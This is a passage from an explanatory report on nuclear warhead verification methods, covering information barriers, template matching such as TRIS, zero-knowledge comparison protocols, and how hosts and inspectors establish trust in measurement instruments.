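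The two governments concluded that the device worked in a laboratory, though their paper gives no error rates. They called it a research tool and said the remaining challenge was to interpret its results for an unknown object in a working facility. Later studies showed why that would be difficult. Reistad, Syed and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating the method of UK*, found discrepancies in how the software fitted peaks and thought its designers had paid too little attention to background radiation. Syed, Hustveit and colleagues (2021), in *Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies*, tried the method on used reactor fuel, which contains many other radioactive substances. The results mostly agreed with those of a standard program, but the other substances caused some errors. A host could deliberately add such substances to cause errors.

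An exercise at a British weapons site in 2010 had already raised the same worry. Norwegians played the inspectors, and British officials played hosts who put security first. The hosts would not explain how the warhead container was built, so the inspectors couldn't judge how well a detector would work through its walls. They also knew too little about the room to rule out a hidden source of radiation. In the end they could not agree on a suitable way to inspect.

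### How a template system works

A template system checks whether an item's radiation resembles that of a known item, so it does not need to measure how much plutonium the item contains. Pantex has used this method since 1994 to confirm the identity of plutonium pits, the cores of warheads, in their containers. These checks are for America's own purposes, so nobody has had to hide the data from foreign inspectors.

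Sandia adapted the method for arms control in the Trusted Radiation Identification System, or TRIS. Its sodium iodide detector is sturdier than a germanium detector but much less precise. Seager, Mitchell and colleagues (2001), in *Trusted Radiation Identification System*, describe the procedure:

1. The operators put a tungsten shield in front of the detector and measure the background. They calibrate the energy scale with two gamma-ray peaks from thorium welding rods inside the instrument.
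2. They remove the shield and measure the reference item. The software sorts the gamma rays into a few broad energy groups and subtracts the background.
3. The instrument signs the resulting template digitally and stores it on a memory chip. Any later change to the template would invalidate the signature.
4. At an inspection, the instrument checks the signature, measures the new item in the same way and compares it with the template.
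5. The display shows whether the item matches.

Seager's later table lists 16 energy groups. One combines two separate ranges, which may be why the original paper counts 17. The software ignores two groups, one because it is too sensitive to calibration errors and the other because it covers a uranium isotope whose amount varies in plutonium.

The comparison uses a reduced chi-square, which is the average squared difference between item and template, measured against the difference that one would expect between genuine items:

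χ²ᵣ = (1/k) × Σ (Nᵢ − Tᵢ)² / σᵢ²

Here k is the number of groups compared, Nᵢ is the item's count in group i, Tᵢ is the template's count and σᵢ² is the expected variance. The variance combines random fluctuation in the counts with an allowance that Sandia set separately for each group to cover normal variation between items of the same type. If the result is below 4, TRIS confirms the match.

The example below uses Sandia's real allowances for four of the groups, but the counts are invented. For simplicity, the random part of the variance is set to twice the template count.

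| Energy group (keV) | Main source | Allowance | Template | Variance | Item A | A's term | Item B | B's term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350–390 | Plutonium-239 | 1% | 10,000 | 30,000 | 10,200 | 1.33 | 10,600 | 12.00 |
| 500–600 | Scattered gamma rays | 10% | 5,000 | 260,000 | 5,300 | 0.35 | 5,300 | 0.35 |
| 600–711 | Americium-241 | 20% | 2,000 | 164,000 | 2,500 | 1.52 | 2,500 | 1.52 |
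| 936–1,090 | Uranium-238 | 1% | 5,000 | 12,500 | 4,900 | 0.80 | 4,500 | 20.00 |
| Total | | | | | | 4.00 | | 33.87 |

For the first group, the variance is 2 × 10,000 for random fluctuation plus (1% of 10,000)², which makes 30,000. TRIS would confirm item A, whose average is 4.00 / 4 = 1.0, and reject item B, whose average is 8.5.

Both items have 25% more counts than the template in the americium group, but this hardly affects the result. Americium builds up as plutonium ages, so two warheads of the same model can differ a lot. Item B fails mainly because its counts in the uranium group are 10% too low, and genuine items should differ there by only about 1%.

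The limit of 4 is lenient. With 14 independent groups and correct allowances, chance alone would cause a genuine item to fail less than once in a million measurements. This leniency also makes a close imitation more likely to pass.

The main evidence that templates can tell warheads apart comes from a demonstration at Pantex, where laboratories tried three systems, including the forerunner of TRIS. *Template Measurement Approach* (Tewell, 2014) reports that the systems could clearly distinguish types of weapon and component, but that recognising an individual item was very difficult. Inspectors would therefore also need tags or seals to prevent a host from presenting the same warhead twice. Tewell also said that finding the right tolerance would require measuring many items, both alike and unlike.

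### A lump of plutonium and a false reference

The source that produced three green lights at Sarov was a 3.5 kg piece of test equipment. Any object with enough weapons-grade plutonium will pass the same tests, whether or not it is a warhead. A state could hand over spare plutonium and receive credit for dismantling a warhead it had kept.

How much this matters depends on the treaty. The Trilateral Initiative aimed to keep plutonium out of weapons permanently, and for that purpose a lump of plutonium matters as much as a pit. Under a treaty that limits warheads, accepting a lump in place of a pit would be a serious loophole. Checking more attributes, such as symmetry, would make a fake harder to build, but each one would also reveal more about the real design.

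Templates are much better at excluding such substitutes if the reference item is genuine. If the host supplies a dummy when the inspectors make the template, later dummies will pass and real warheads will fail. The inspectors can't detect this from the template because it is secret.

Tewell suggests making the template from a warhead just removed from its delivery vehicle, or checking the reference item's attributes first. Taking a warhead from a missile is more convincing, since a state is unlikely to keep dummies on missiles it relies on for deterrence. An attribute check alone would have the original weakness, because the 3.5 kg test source could pass it and become the reference item.

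The template also has to last as long as the treaty does. The inspectors can't hold it, because it contains classified data, and if the host holds it, the inspectors need to know that it hasn't changed. TRIS uses its digital signature to check this. The host and the inspectors each supply a random number, and the instrument combines them into a signing key that neither side knows and that is lost when the power goes off. The inspectors have to trust the electronics that made the key and checked the signature, and they can never see any part of the template.

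Neither method handles false alarms well. If a genuine warhead fails the test, the two sides can repeat the measurement, but the inspectors cannot examine the spectrum to find out why it failed.

### Templates on punched cards

Glaser and colleagues proposed physical public templates to make the stored secret easier to trust. The host stores the template on a punched card, which records data as holes. A simple electromechanical reader can read the card, and would be easier to check than a device with its own processor and memory.

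The host first measures a warhead in private and divides its spectrum into 12 energy bins. The card has room for 512 bits, of which 288 hold the counts for the 12 bins and 16 help detect reading errors. The host chooses the other 208 freely.

When the inspectors are present, the instrument reads the card and displays a cryptographic hash of its contents. The hash is a commitment, which means the host can't alter the card without changing the hash, and the inspectors can't work backwards from the hash to the counts. The 208 extra bits prevent the inspectors from finding the counts by trying plausible sets until one gives the right hash.

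The instrument then measures a trusted warhead, which the inspectors might choose from a missile. If the warhead matches the card, both sides accept the card for future use. At each later inspection, the inspectors only need to check that the hash has not changed.

The card also lets the host disclose part of the template, because the two sides can cover it with a mask that has holes over certain bits. One mask would show that the counts in some bins are below 8,192 without showing the exact counts. Another would reveal the whole bin that contains the thorium calibration peak, which would help inspectors detect a hidden source meant to upset the calibration. If the host later agrees to disclose more, it needs only a new mask, but it cannot make a disclosed number secret again. TRIS cannot reveal only part of a template because it signs the whole template as a single file.

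The team tested the comparison on a 4.5 kg plutonium ball in Nevada. Each measurement collected 262,144 counts, which would take two or three minutes. The software used a simpler formula than TRIS:

χ² = Σ (Nᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

With a limit of 30, random fluctuation should cause about one genuine item in 1,000 to fail. All 100 measurements of the ball gave results well below 30.

That shows the instrument was consistent, but not that it would work on real warheads, which vary. The formula does not allow for differences between items of the same type. If a bin in the template holds 20,000 counts and a genuine warhead differs by 2%, or 400 counts, that bin adds 400² / 20,000 = 8 to the total. Four such bins would be enough for the warhead to fail. Glaser and colleagues acknowledge that variation between warheads would spread the results and that the two sides would have to negotiate the limit. The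 test also did not include an object that should fail.

The card makes it much easier for inspectors to know that the template hasn't changed. The host must still guard a secret card, and the instrument must still hold the secret in memory during each measurement. The card also doesn't help prove that the first warhead was genuine. Zero-knowledge methods, which compare two warheads directly, remove the stored secret but still need a trusted reference.

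### After New START

No treaty has used an information barrier to check a warhead. The nearest precedent is still from 2000, when the Russian delegation watched the laboratories measure an American weapon component. According to Glaser and colleagues, no one had successfully authenticated such a barrier as of 2020.

*Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* (Hamel, Hammon et al., 2024) describes a new version of Sandia's instrument, with modern electronics and separate sealed cases for the classified and unclassified parts. Perry and Zhukov instead describe a cryptographic system for tracking declared warheads without intrusive physical inspections. It could show that a state's declarations are consistent with a treaty's limits, but inspectors would still need a way to confirm that a declared object is a warhead.

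The political setting has worsened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they discussed a new deal. When the six months ended, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that the two sides were not in talks. Russia had offered to keep the main limits, while the United States wanted a better agreement that included China.

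In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that US-Russia arms control talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). In November the American, Russian and Chinese leaders agreed at a summit in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova 2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

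New START did not need an information barrier, because it counted warheads through the missiles and bombers that carried them. But a template system needs a reference warhead that inspectors trust, and the most convincing source is a missile on active duty. No treaty between the United States and Russia now gives inspectors access to such missiles.

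## Zero-knowledge comparison of warheads

An electronic template system measures a warhead's radiation and then has to keep the measurement secret. *Hardware Security at the Limit* (Glaser, 2018) reports that almost thirty years of research on information barriers had produced no widely accepted system. Several groups have therefore looked for ways to compare warheads without recording any secret information. They took the idea from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

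### Comparing two bags of marbles

In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain such a proof with marbles. A host has two bags and wants to prove that they contain the same number of marbles without revealing the number.

1. The host prepares ten pairs of buckets. Both buckets in a pair get the same large, random number of marbles.
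2. The inspector chooses nine of the pairs and checks that the buckets in each pair match.
3. The host pours one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair.
4. The inspector counts the marbles in those two buckets and accepts the proof if the totals are equal.

Suppose each bag holds 37 marbles and the last two buckets already held 81,204 each. The inspector counts 81,241 in both and learns almost nothing about how many marbles were in each bag. If the bags held 37 and 30, the host could hide the difference by putting seven extra marbles in one bucket. But this would work only if the inspector happened to leave that pair unchecked, a 1 in 10 chance. If they played the game twice, the chance would fall to 1 in 100.

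A good proof has to be complete, meaning that an honest host passes, and sound, meaning that a dishonest host fails, both with high probability. Cryptographers mostly use zero-knowledge proofs for statements about data, such as the claim that a computer ran a program correctly, but a proof about a warhead has to include a physical measurement.

### Preloaded detectors

In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), the same three researchers replaced the marbles with neutrons. A beam of fast neutrons passes through the warhead and hits an array of detectors behind it. More neutrons get through where there is less material, so the counts form an image like an X-ray. That image would be highly sensitive, so the method is designed so that nobody sees it.

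The detectors work without electronics. Each is a tube of gel containing tiny droplets of liquid that are ready to boil. A droplet triggered by a fast neutron expands into a visible bubble. The bubbles stay in the gel and accumulate over several exposures, so the host can add bubbles before the inspection.

The two sides first agree on a level, N_max, which is the count a detector would reach with nothing in the beam. The host then measures the warhead in private and preloads each detector with the complement of the expected count:

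preload = N_max − expected count from a genuine item

A genuine warhead brings every detector's count up to N_max, the same count as with nothing in the beam. The invented example below has three detectors and an N_max of 1,000. The fake warhead lacks some of the dense material that a genuine one has in front of detector 2.

| Detector | Count through genuine item | Secret preload | Total for genuine item | Count through fake | Total for fake |
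|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 600 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 420 | 1,120 |
| 3 | 450 | 550 | 1,000 | 450 | 1,000 |

Real counts typically fluctuate by about their square root, which is 32 for a count of 1,000. A genuine item might give 1,021, 968 and 1,007. The fake's excess of 120 is almost four times the typical fluctuation, so chance would rarely produce it.

The size of the fluctuations must not reveal anything either. If the host could put exactly 700 bubbles in detector 2, only the 300 from the warhead would vary, typically by about 17. In detector 1, the 600 from the warhead would vary by about 24. After many inspections, the inspector could work out the image from these differences alone.

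The host avoids this by using neutrons to make the preload, so that the preload fluctuates too. Neutron counts follow a Poisson distribution, and the sum of two independent Poisson counts is also Poisson. Every total therefore has an average of 1,000 and a typical fluctuation of 32, however much of it came from the warhead. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) point out in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* that the inspector could have generated such numbers without a warhead, and so learns nothing from them.

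### The odds for a cheating host

A dishonest host could give the fake its own preload of 400, 580 and 550, making all three totals 1,000. To prevent this, one of the items is a trusted reference warhead, and the inspector chooses at random which set of detectors goes with which item. If the host brings one genuine and one fake preload, there is a 50% chance that the inspector will swap them. Detector 2 would then read about 880 for the reference and 1,120 for the fake.

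If the measurement always detects a wrong pairing, the host's chance of surviving five rounds is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Philippe and colleagues give a more general limit for one round:

chance of escape ≤ 1/n + β(1 − 1/n)

Here n is the number of items, including the reference, and β is the chance that noise hides a wrong pairing. The host is most likely to escape detection with either a single fake or fakes for everything except the reference. With five fakes among ten items, only one of the 252 ways of distributing the preloads would pair every item correctly.

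The table applies the formula to repeated rounds. It assumes that for each round the host prepares new preloads and the inspector makes a new random choice.

| Rounds | Two items, β = 0 | Two items, β = 0.1 | Ten items, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 55% | 19% |
| 2 | 25% | 30% | 3.6% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 17% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 5.0% | 0.02% |

Repeating the test also makes an honest host more likely to fail at least once. If a genuine item fails 1% of the time, five rounds with ten items amount to 50 tests, and the chance of at least one failure is about 40%.

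Zero-knowledge comparison is also slow. In 2014 a panel of weapons-laboratory specialists reviewed the proposal at Sandia National Laboratories. *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015) gives the panel's view that cryptographers can repeat a test until errors no longer matter, but that one warhead measurement could take tens of minutes to hours. The panel doubted that anyone could do many more than a few tens of measurements per item.

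### The neutron experiment

Philippe and colleagues built a small version at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. They used two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel in place of warhead components and hid them under an aluminium hood, with a row of seven bubble detectors behind it. Each exposure took about four minutes, and the team added up ten exposures for each object, which gave an N_max of 1,191.

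To judge each result, they calculated

T = Σ (N − N_max)² / (2N_max + N_ref)

where N is a detector's total and N_ref is the count through the reference object. In an ideal system the denominator would be just N_max. It was larger here because the team's calibration and its measurement of the reference added noise of their own. The typical fluctuation was about 54 bubbles instead of 35. With seven detectors, a matching object should give a T of around 7.

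| Object under the hood | T | Chance that a matching object would score this high |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 6.60 | 47% |
| Mirror image of the reference | 453.35 | Below 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube added or removed (two tests) | 132.72 and 87.80 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ or less |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 17.88 | 1.3% |

The method easily detected the larger changes. But if the two sides had set the limit so that 1% of genuine items failed, the object with the aluminium cube would have passed. Longer exposures would help, because the difference grows in proportion to the count, while the noise grows only with its square root. The result for the matching object is consistent with zero knowledge, but a single comparison on seven detectors could not have revealed a small leak.

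The experiment used one orientation, one neutron energy and no nuclear material. Fast neutrons are poor at distinguishing isotopes and, in some cases, elements, so a host could replace plutonium with a carefully chosen substitute. The full protocol lets inspectors choose among several angles and energies, partly to make such a substitution harder.

### Hiding the measurement with a secret foil

*Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016), by Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), proposed a method that identifies isotopes directly. It uses nuclear resonance fluorescence, in which a nucleus absorbs a gamma ray of a particular energy and then emits another. Each isotope has its own set of these energies.

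A beam of high-energy X-rays passes through the warhead, and each isotope inside removes some of the rays at energies specific to that isotope. The remaining rays hit a foil that contains the same isotopes in amounts only the host knows. The foil then emits gamma rays, which detectors record. The more of an isotope the warhead contains, the weaker that isotope's signal from the foil. Lead shielding blocks the detectors' view of the warhead.

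For example, suppose a foil would produce 1,000 counts at a plutonium energy with no warhead in the beam. If the warhead absorbs 60% of the rays at that energy, the detectors record 400. A thinner foil that would produce 800 counts, combined with a warhead that absorbs 50%, also gives 400. An inspector who sees 400 can't tell these cases apart. But if a fake absorbs only 30%, the detectors record 700 with the first foil, and the inspector can see that the fake differs from the reference.

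The inspector also measures the items from random angles. A fake might contain the right materials in the wrong shape, but it would be hard to build one that matched a real warhead from several directions. Kemp argued that building a new weapon would be easier than fooling the system.

The 2016 results came from simulations of a Soviet warhead. Murphy (2016), in *Researchers develop a 'physical cryptography' for secure and accurate accounting*, reports that two 21-second measurements could detect a standard set of fakes more than 99.9% of the time. In Danagoulian's slides on the work, replacing weapons-grade plutonium with uranium-238 changed the strongest signal by 107 standard deviations. Substituting lower-grade plutonium was harder to detect but still changed the signal by 14.6 standard deviations.

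Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2017), in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, tested the method on real objects. Their "warheads" were plates of depleted uranium, 3.18 mm thick or double that, between layers of plastic that represented explosives. For the fakes, they replaced the uranium with lead of almost exactly the same mass per unit area, so an ordinary X-ray would probably have missed the change. They expressed each result as

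ν = (T_candidate − T_template) / √(δ²_candidate + δ²_template)

where T is the combined strength of six uranium signals and δ is its uncertainty. They suggested raising an alarm at 3 or 5 standard deviations, depending on whether false alarms or missed fakes mattered more.

| Object | Template | Difference, ν |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine object, measured again the next day | Thin | 1.7 |
| All uranium replaced with lead | Thin | 7.9 |
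| The same fake, measured again | Thin | 9.8 |
| All uranium replaced with lead | Thick | 10.7 |
| Half the uranium replaced with lead | Thick | 4.6 |

An alarm threshold of 3 would have caught every fake and passed the genuine object, while a threshold of 5 would have missed the half-lead fake. The test provides little evidence of how often genuine warheads would fail, because the only genuine candidate was the template object itself. Even that object differed by 1.7, mainly because the beam varied from day to day.

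The measurements took about an hour per object. Real warheads are thicker, and their plutonium-239 and uranium-235 give weaker signals. For the most difficult plutonium design in the team's estimates, the same equipment would have needed about 13,000 times as much exposure. A dedicated facility costing about $5 million, with a beam 200 times stronger and ten times as many detectors, would cut this to about five hours per angle. A thick uranium design would take 15 to 20 minutes. The simulated Soviet warhead was much thinner than these designs, which helps explain the 21-second figure.

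Vavrek and colleagues also acknowledge that the method is not zero-knowledge, because the inspector sees the spectrum from the foil. An isotope may produce several signals, and an inspector who combined them might estimate how much of it the warhead contains. The host can prevent this by putting extra plates of warhead material in the beam, so that the inspector could work out only the total for the warhead and plates. The team left these plates out of its test because they would have weakened the beam.

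MIT researchers later tried a similar method with neutrons, which nuclei also absorb at characteristic energies. *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena* (Hecla and Danagoulian, 2018) simulated a version that revealed nothing about a warhead's isotopes or shape. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) then showed experimentally that the basic measurement was feasible.

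### Cancelling one warhead with another

The Princeton and MIT methods both put a secret into the equipment, as a preload or a foil, so the inspector can't examine everything. Sandia's CONFIDANTE system contains no secret. Marleau and Brubaker, in *An Implementation of Zero Knowledge Confirmation using a Two-dimensional Time-Encoded Imaging System*, describe a single neutron detector inside a rotating cylindrical mask. Each half of the mask is the inverse of the other, with solid material opposite every opening.

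The host places two items on opposite sides of the mask. In the simplest case, half the cylinder is open and half is solid. Suppose an item contributes 100 counts a minute through the open half and 20 through the solid half, which lets some neutrons through. Two identical items give 100 + 20 = 120, and 20 + 100 = 120 after half a turn. If one item is 20% weaker, the total is 100 + 16 = 116 in one position and 20 + 80 = 100 in the other. With a more complicated pattern of openings, the count also varies if the items have different shapes.

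The team measured the variation in the counts with Feynman Y, the variance divided by the average, minus one. It is close to zero if the counts contain only random noise. In simulations, it was 0.075 for two identical objects, 3.1 for two different ones and 23.2 for one object alone.

Sandia later tested CONFIDANTE on plutonium oxide hemispheres and built a gamma-ray version called COGNIZANT. The project's *Final Summary Report* (Marleau, 2025) describes a simple inspection procedure. The host turns the mask to a position it chooses, and a basic counter records neutrons for an agreed time. An alarm goes off if the count falls outside agreed limits. The parties repeat this for several mask positions, and the inspectors see only whether there was an alarm.

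This protects the host better than showing the inspectors every count, but it gives up some of the openness that made the system attractive. Inspectors can still open the instrument beforehand and test it with a trusted neutron source.

The laboratory tests used pairs of moving radiation sources that traced rings. The rings in a matching pair had the same radius, such as 5 cm, while in a mismatched pair one was 2 cm larger. Sweany, Marleau and colleagues (2025) report in *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement* that alarm rates over twenty trials agreed with their model. They judged the rates high enough to encourage a state to comply, a lower standard than catching every fake.

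In August 2025 the team took both systems to Pantex and measured two assemblies that resembled nuclear weapons but had no high explosives or electrical parts. These assemblies were far more realistic than metal cubes or uranium plates. Marleau reports that the data showed both a match and a mismatch, with neutrons and with gamma rays. However, if no identical pair was available, the plan was to create the match by measuring the same assembly twice. Such a match would not reflect any differences between separately built warheads.

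Vavrek and colleagues noted that a neutron source of similar shape and strength might fool CONFIDANTE, which compares where neutrons come from and how many there are. Using COGNIZANT as well should make this harder, because a fake would also have to match the gamma rays.

### What a failed match reveals

All these methods protect the host best when the items match. In the three-detector example, an inspector who knew that the host had made the fake by removing material would learn where it was missing. This risk of disclosure gives a host some reason not to cheat, but an honest host faces it too, because equipment can fail.

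Marleau and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the neutron source never switches on. The detectors would then show only the preload of 400, 700 and 550. The inspector could subtract these from 1,000 and recover the secret image of 600, 300 and 450.

A small error can reveal the same information over many measurements. Suppose the source always delivers 2% too few neutrons. The totals then fall short by an average of 12, 6 and 9, too little to notice in one measurement, where the typical fluctuation is 32. But over 100 measurements the fluctuation in the average falls to about 3, and the pattern begins to show. The inspector would need to keep the counts from each inspection, so the host has good reason to forbid that.

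The warhead must also be aligned precisely. If it is slightly out of place, its edges appear as a line of high counts beside a line of low ones. CONFIDANTE has the same problem. Sandia National Laboratories' *Overcoming the trust barrier in nuclear weapons verification measurements* quotes Marleau's warning that "a slight misalignment could reveal outlines".

One remedy is to shuffle the bubble detectors after the measurement and count the bubbles in each without recording its position. The inspector could still see whether any count was wrong, but not where. The panel thought that even the spread of the shuffled counts might reveal something. The host could instead check the results before showing them to the inspector, but this would also let the host withhold a result that exposed a fake warhead.

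The panel also wanted inspectors to see the system reject a false item, to show that it doesn't pass everything. With preloaded detectors, this demonstration would reveal part of the preload.

### References and normal variation

A perfect comparison shows only that the items are alike. The Sandia panel pointed out that the items a host declares could all be identical empty containers. The panel saw no way to avoid needing a reference warhead that inspectors already trust, and the preloaded method needs that warhead at every inspection.

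The panel suggested that inspectors could improve on taking a single warhead from a missile by choosing several missiles at random from a large field and using the same comparison method to check that their warheads match. To defeat this, a host would have had to install fakes across much of its deployed force.

Inspectors using CONFIDANTE could use the trusted reference warhead, A, less often. If item B matches A, they can later compare item C with B. They would have to keep B under continuous watch, and small permitted differences might add up along a long chain of comparisons.

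Genuine warheads of the same type also vary, and more precise measurements are more likely to detect the variation. Suppose normal variation changes one detector's total by 1%. With an N_max of 1,000, that is 10 counts, well within the typical fluctuation of 32. With an N_max of 100,000, it is 1,000 counts against a fluctuation of 316, and a genuine warhead may fail. The two sides therefore can't keep increasing the exposure until they can detect every fake. Such a failure would also show the inspector how two genuine warheads differ.

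None of the published experiments described above measured this variation in a set of real warheads. Fichtlscherer and Kütt (2024), in *Uniqueness, Reproducibility and Discrimination of Nuclear Warhead Gamma Signatures*, call it an open question whether a warhead's radiation is unique, and use simulated warheads to study whether a fake could imitate a real one.

### A neural network instead of a reference

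Researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy tried to do without a reference warhead. *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm Based on Interactive Zero Knowledge* (Lyu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network they trained to recognise whether an item contains enough highly enriched uranium for a chain reaction.

In this design, a neutron source splits some of the item's uranium-235, which releases more neutrons. These neutrons pass through a 10 cm polyethylene board with 400 holes and reach an array of 1,024 bubble detectors. The host fills 60% of the holes with polyethylene rods in a secret random pattern, which distorts the image of the warhead. The network uses the detector counts to classify the item as genuine or fake.

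All the data came from computer simulations. One simulated warhead had a core of 12 kg of uranium, 96.3% of it uranium-235. For the fakes, the team reduced the enrichment to 49% or removed 4 kg of the uranium. The paper shows clear differences between the simulated images of genuine and fake items, but gives no error rate for the network and describes no physical test. The Star's *China unveils world’s first AI nuke inspector* (2025) reported that the researchers had completed only the first step. An earlier paper, *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads*, proposed combining neural networks with encrypted data to verify warheads.

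The claim to zero knowledge is also weaker for the Chinese scheme than for the preloaded detectors, where a genuine item produces the same distribution of counts whatever its design. The Chinese scheme uses a board to scramble the image, but the counts still depend on how much uranium-235 the item contains, and the network uses this difference to detect fakes. An inspector who sees the counts might be able to estimate that amount, or recover some of the item's shape by averaging the results from many boards. The paper shows that the images look scrambled, but does not prove that they contain no other information.

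Lyu and colleagues compare their method to a ring-shaped tunnel with a locked door halfway round. Someone who claims to know the door's password enters by either path, and a watcher then calls out which path to return by. A person without the password can comply only if they entered by that path, which has a 50% chance each time, so the chance of succeeding 16 times in a row is 1 in 65,536. This calculation doesn't give the odds of a fake warhead passing, because the network might make the same mistake with every board.

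The network also accepts loose pieces of uranium with the same mass and enrichment as a warhead's core. The team intended this and took it as evidence that the method does not depend on a warhead's design. But accepting loose pieces makes the scheme an attribute test, with the same loophole as the plutonium tests at Sarov.

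## How host and inspector each come to trust the instrument

A warhead test that is sound in principle will not convince inspectors who do not trust the machine that ran it. In the early 2000s, Russian inspectors visiting the United States saw a green light that was supposed to confirm that a weapon component was real. According to Princeton Engineering's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads* (2019), one of them remarked that the test proved only that the Americans had a green LED connected to a battery.

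### Who examines the device last

MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, describe a conflict in which each side wants to be the last to examine the device in private before the measurement. The host can't be sure that the device won't leak secrets if the inspector examines it last, and the inspector can't be sure that the result will be true if the host does. The inspector can't settle the matter by examining the device afterwards, because the host will not readily hand it over once it has measured a warhead.

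Both sides fear that the instrument might contain a hidden function. *Trusted Processor* (Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues, 2007), a joint paper from Sandia and the Russian weapons laboratory VNIITF, uses the term "hidden switch" for anything that lets an instrument work correctly in tests but give false results in real use. A hidden switch needs hardware or software that can alter the result, and a way to activate it. Designers can therefore look for the hidden function itself or try to block every signal that might activate it. The host similarly worries that a hidden function could store or transmit its secrets.

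MacArthur and colleagues note that the host wants total confidence, while the usual definition of authentication calls for only "appropriate" confidence for the inspector. They think this difference matters less than it seems, because either side can veto a design and most treaties are reciprocal, so each side serves as both host and inspector. Reciprocity would not help if the inspectors came from the IAEA or from a state without nuclear weapons.

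### Joint and published designs

If the two sides design the device together, neither can include a component that the other does not understand. MacArthur and colleagues list 14 design principles, such as simplicity and complete documentation, and 10 of them serve both sides. Each side would also keep an identical reference copy. The AVNG project at Sarov only partly demonstrated this kind of joint development.

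Norway and the United Kingdom wrote the software for their joint barrier in both Ada and assembly code to find out which version was easier to authenticate. A compiler has to translate Ada into the processor's instructions, while assembly code corresponds almost directly to them. Assembly code is harder to read, but people checking it don't have to trust a compiler. The two governments concluded that joint design can help build confidence, but they called authenticating the equipment and guarding it afterwards "elaborate and time-consuming".

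Publishing the design also lets outsiders look for faults. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, wanted the source code of all software and firmware (the software built into a device) open to inspection. Manufacturers' proprietary code often makes that impossible.

Kryukov and colleagues argued that full documentation will always expose a hidden switch in software, because reviewers can check every instruction. This is plausible for a very short program, but it does not work for hardware, because even complete drawings can't show that the silicon in a particular chip matches them.

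As a partial solution, Tolk suggested buying parts anonymously, so that an adversary would not know which ones to alter. Tolk also suggested buying enough critical chips for the whole life of the treaty, preferably from one production batch so that they would be easier to compare. These measures cost little, but each side may still distrust parts the other bought.

### Choosing units at random

MacArthur and colleagues proposed random selection to avoid the dispute over which side examines the device last. The host certifies several identical copies of the device. The inspector chooses one for the measurement and takes at least one other home to dismantle, and the two sides keep the rest as spares under joint seal. The host does not mind which copy the inspector chooses because it has certified them all, and the inspector knows that the host could not predict the choice.

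The protection depends on the number of copies. Suppose there are ten, the host has altered some of them, and dismantling a copy always reveals an alteration. The host succeeds if the inspector uses an altered copy and dismantles only sound ones. If the inspector dismantles one copy, the host does best by altering five, which gives it a 5/10 × 5/9 = 28% chance of success.

| Copies dismantled, out of ten | Host's best number to alter | Host's chance of success |
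|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 28% |
| 2 | 3 | 18% |
| 4 | 2 | 11% |
| 9 | 1 | 10% |

Dismantling more than four copies hardly helps. If the host alters only one, the inspector has a 1 in 10 chance of picking it for the measurement, however many of the others are dismantled. Lowering that risk requires more copies to choose from.

*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes the reverse arrangement, in which the inspector supplies n copies and the host destroys all but two in checking them. The paper gives the chance of an undetected substitution as 2/[n(n − 1)], or 2.2% for ten copies. But that is the chance that both altered copies survive if the inspector altered exactly two. If the inspector altered only one, it would survive with probability 2/n, or 20% for ten copies, and one leaking device might be enough.

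Random selection also requires a lot of guarding. The host has to watch all the copies from certification onwards, and the inspector has to watch both the copy used for the measurement and the copy taken home. MacArthur and colleagues warn that this can become cumbersome and expensive, and that the practical details are not well understood. Tolk adds that a device cannot go through the procedure once it has measured a sensitive item. The inspector can therefore dismantle other copies of the device, but not the one that produced the result.

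### Test sources

Inspectors can check a device by measuring something whose properties they know. This shows that the detector works and the analysis gives the right answer. But Tolk stresses that such a test will not reveal a hidden switch, which by definition stays inactive during tests.

Even an ordinary test of a warhead instrument is difficult. A realistic source would contain several kilograms of plutonium or uranium, and the test would take place in the host's building. MacArthur and colleagues could not easily see how an inspector could put such a source in the machine without the host knowing which one it was. An electronic pulse generator could imitate the signals but would not test the detector itself.

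Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, suggest a less predictable test. Before handing over the device, the inspector runs it through a secret, random series of settings, including abnormal ones, and records the results. When the device comes back, the inspector repeats the series. Radioactive decay is random, so the two sets of spectra will never be identical, and the inspector has to judge whether they differ by more than chance:

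χ²/ν = (1/J) × Σ (p − p′)² / (p + p′)

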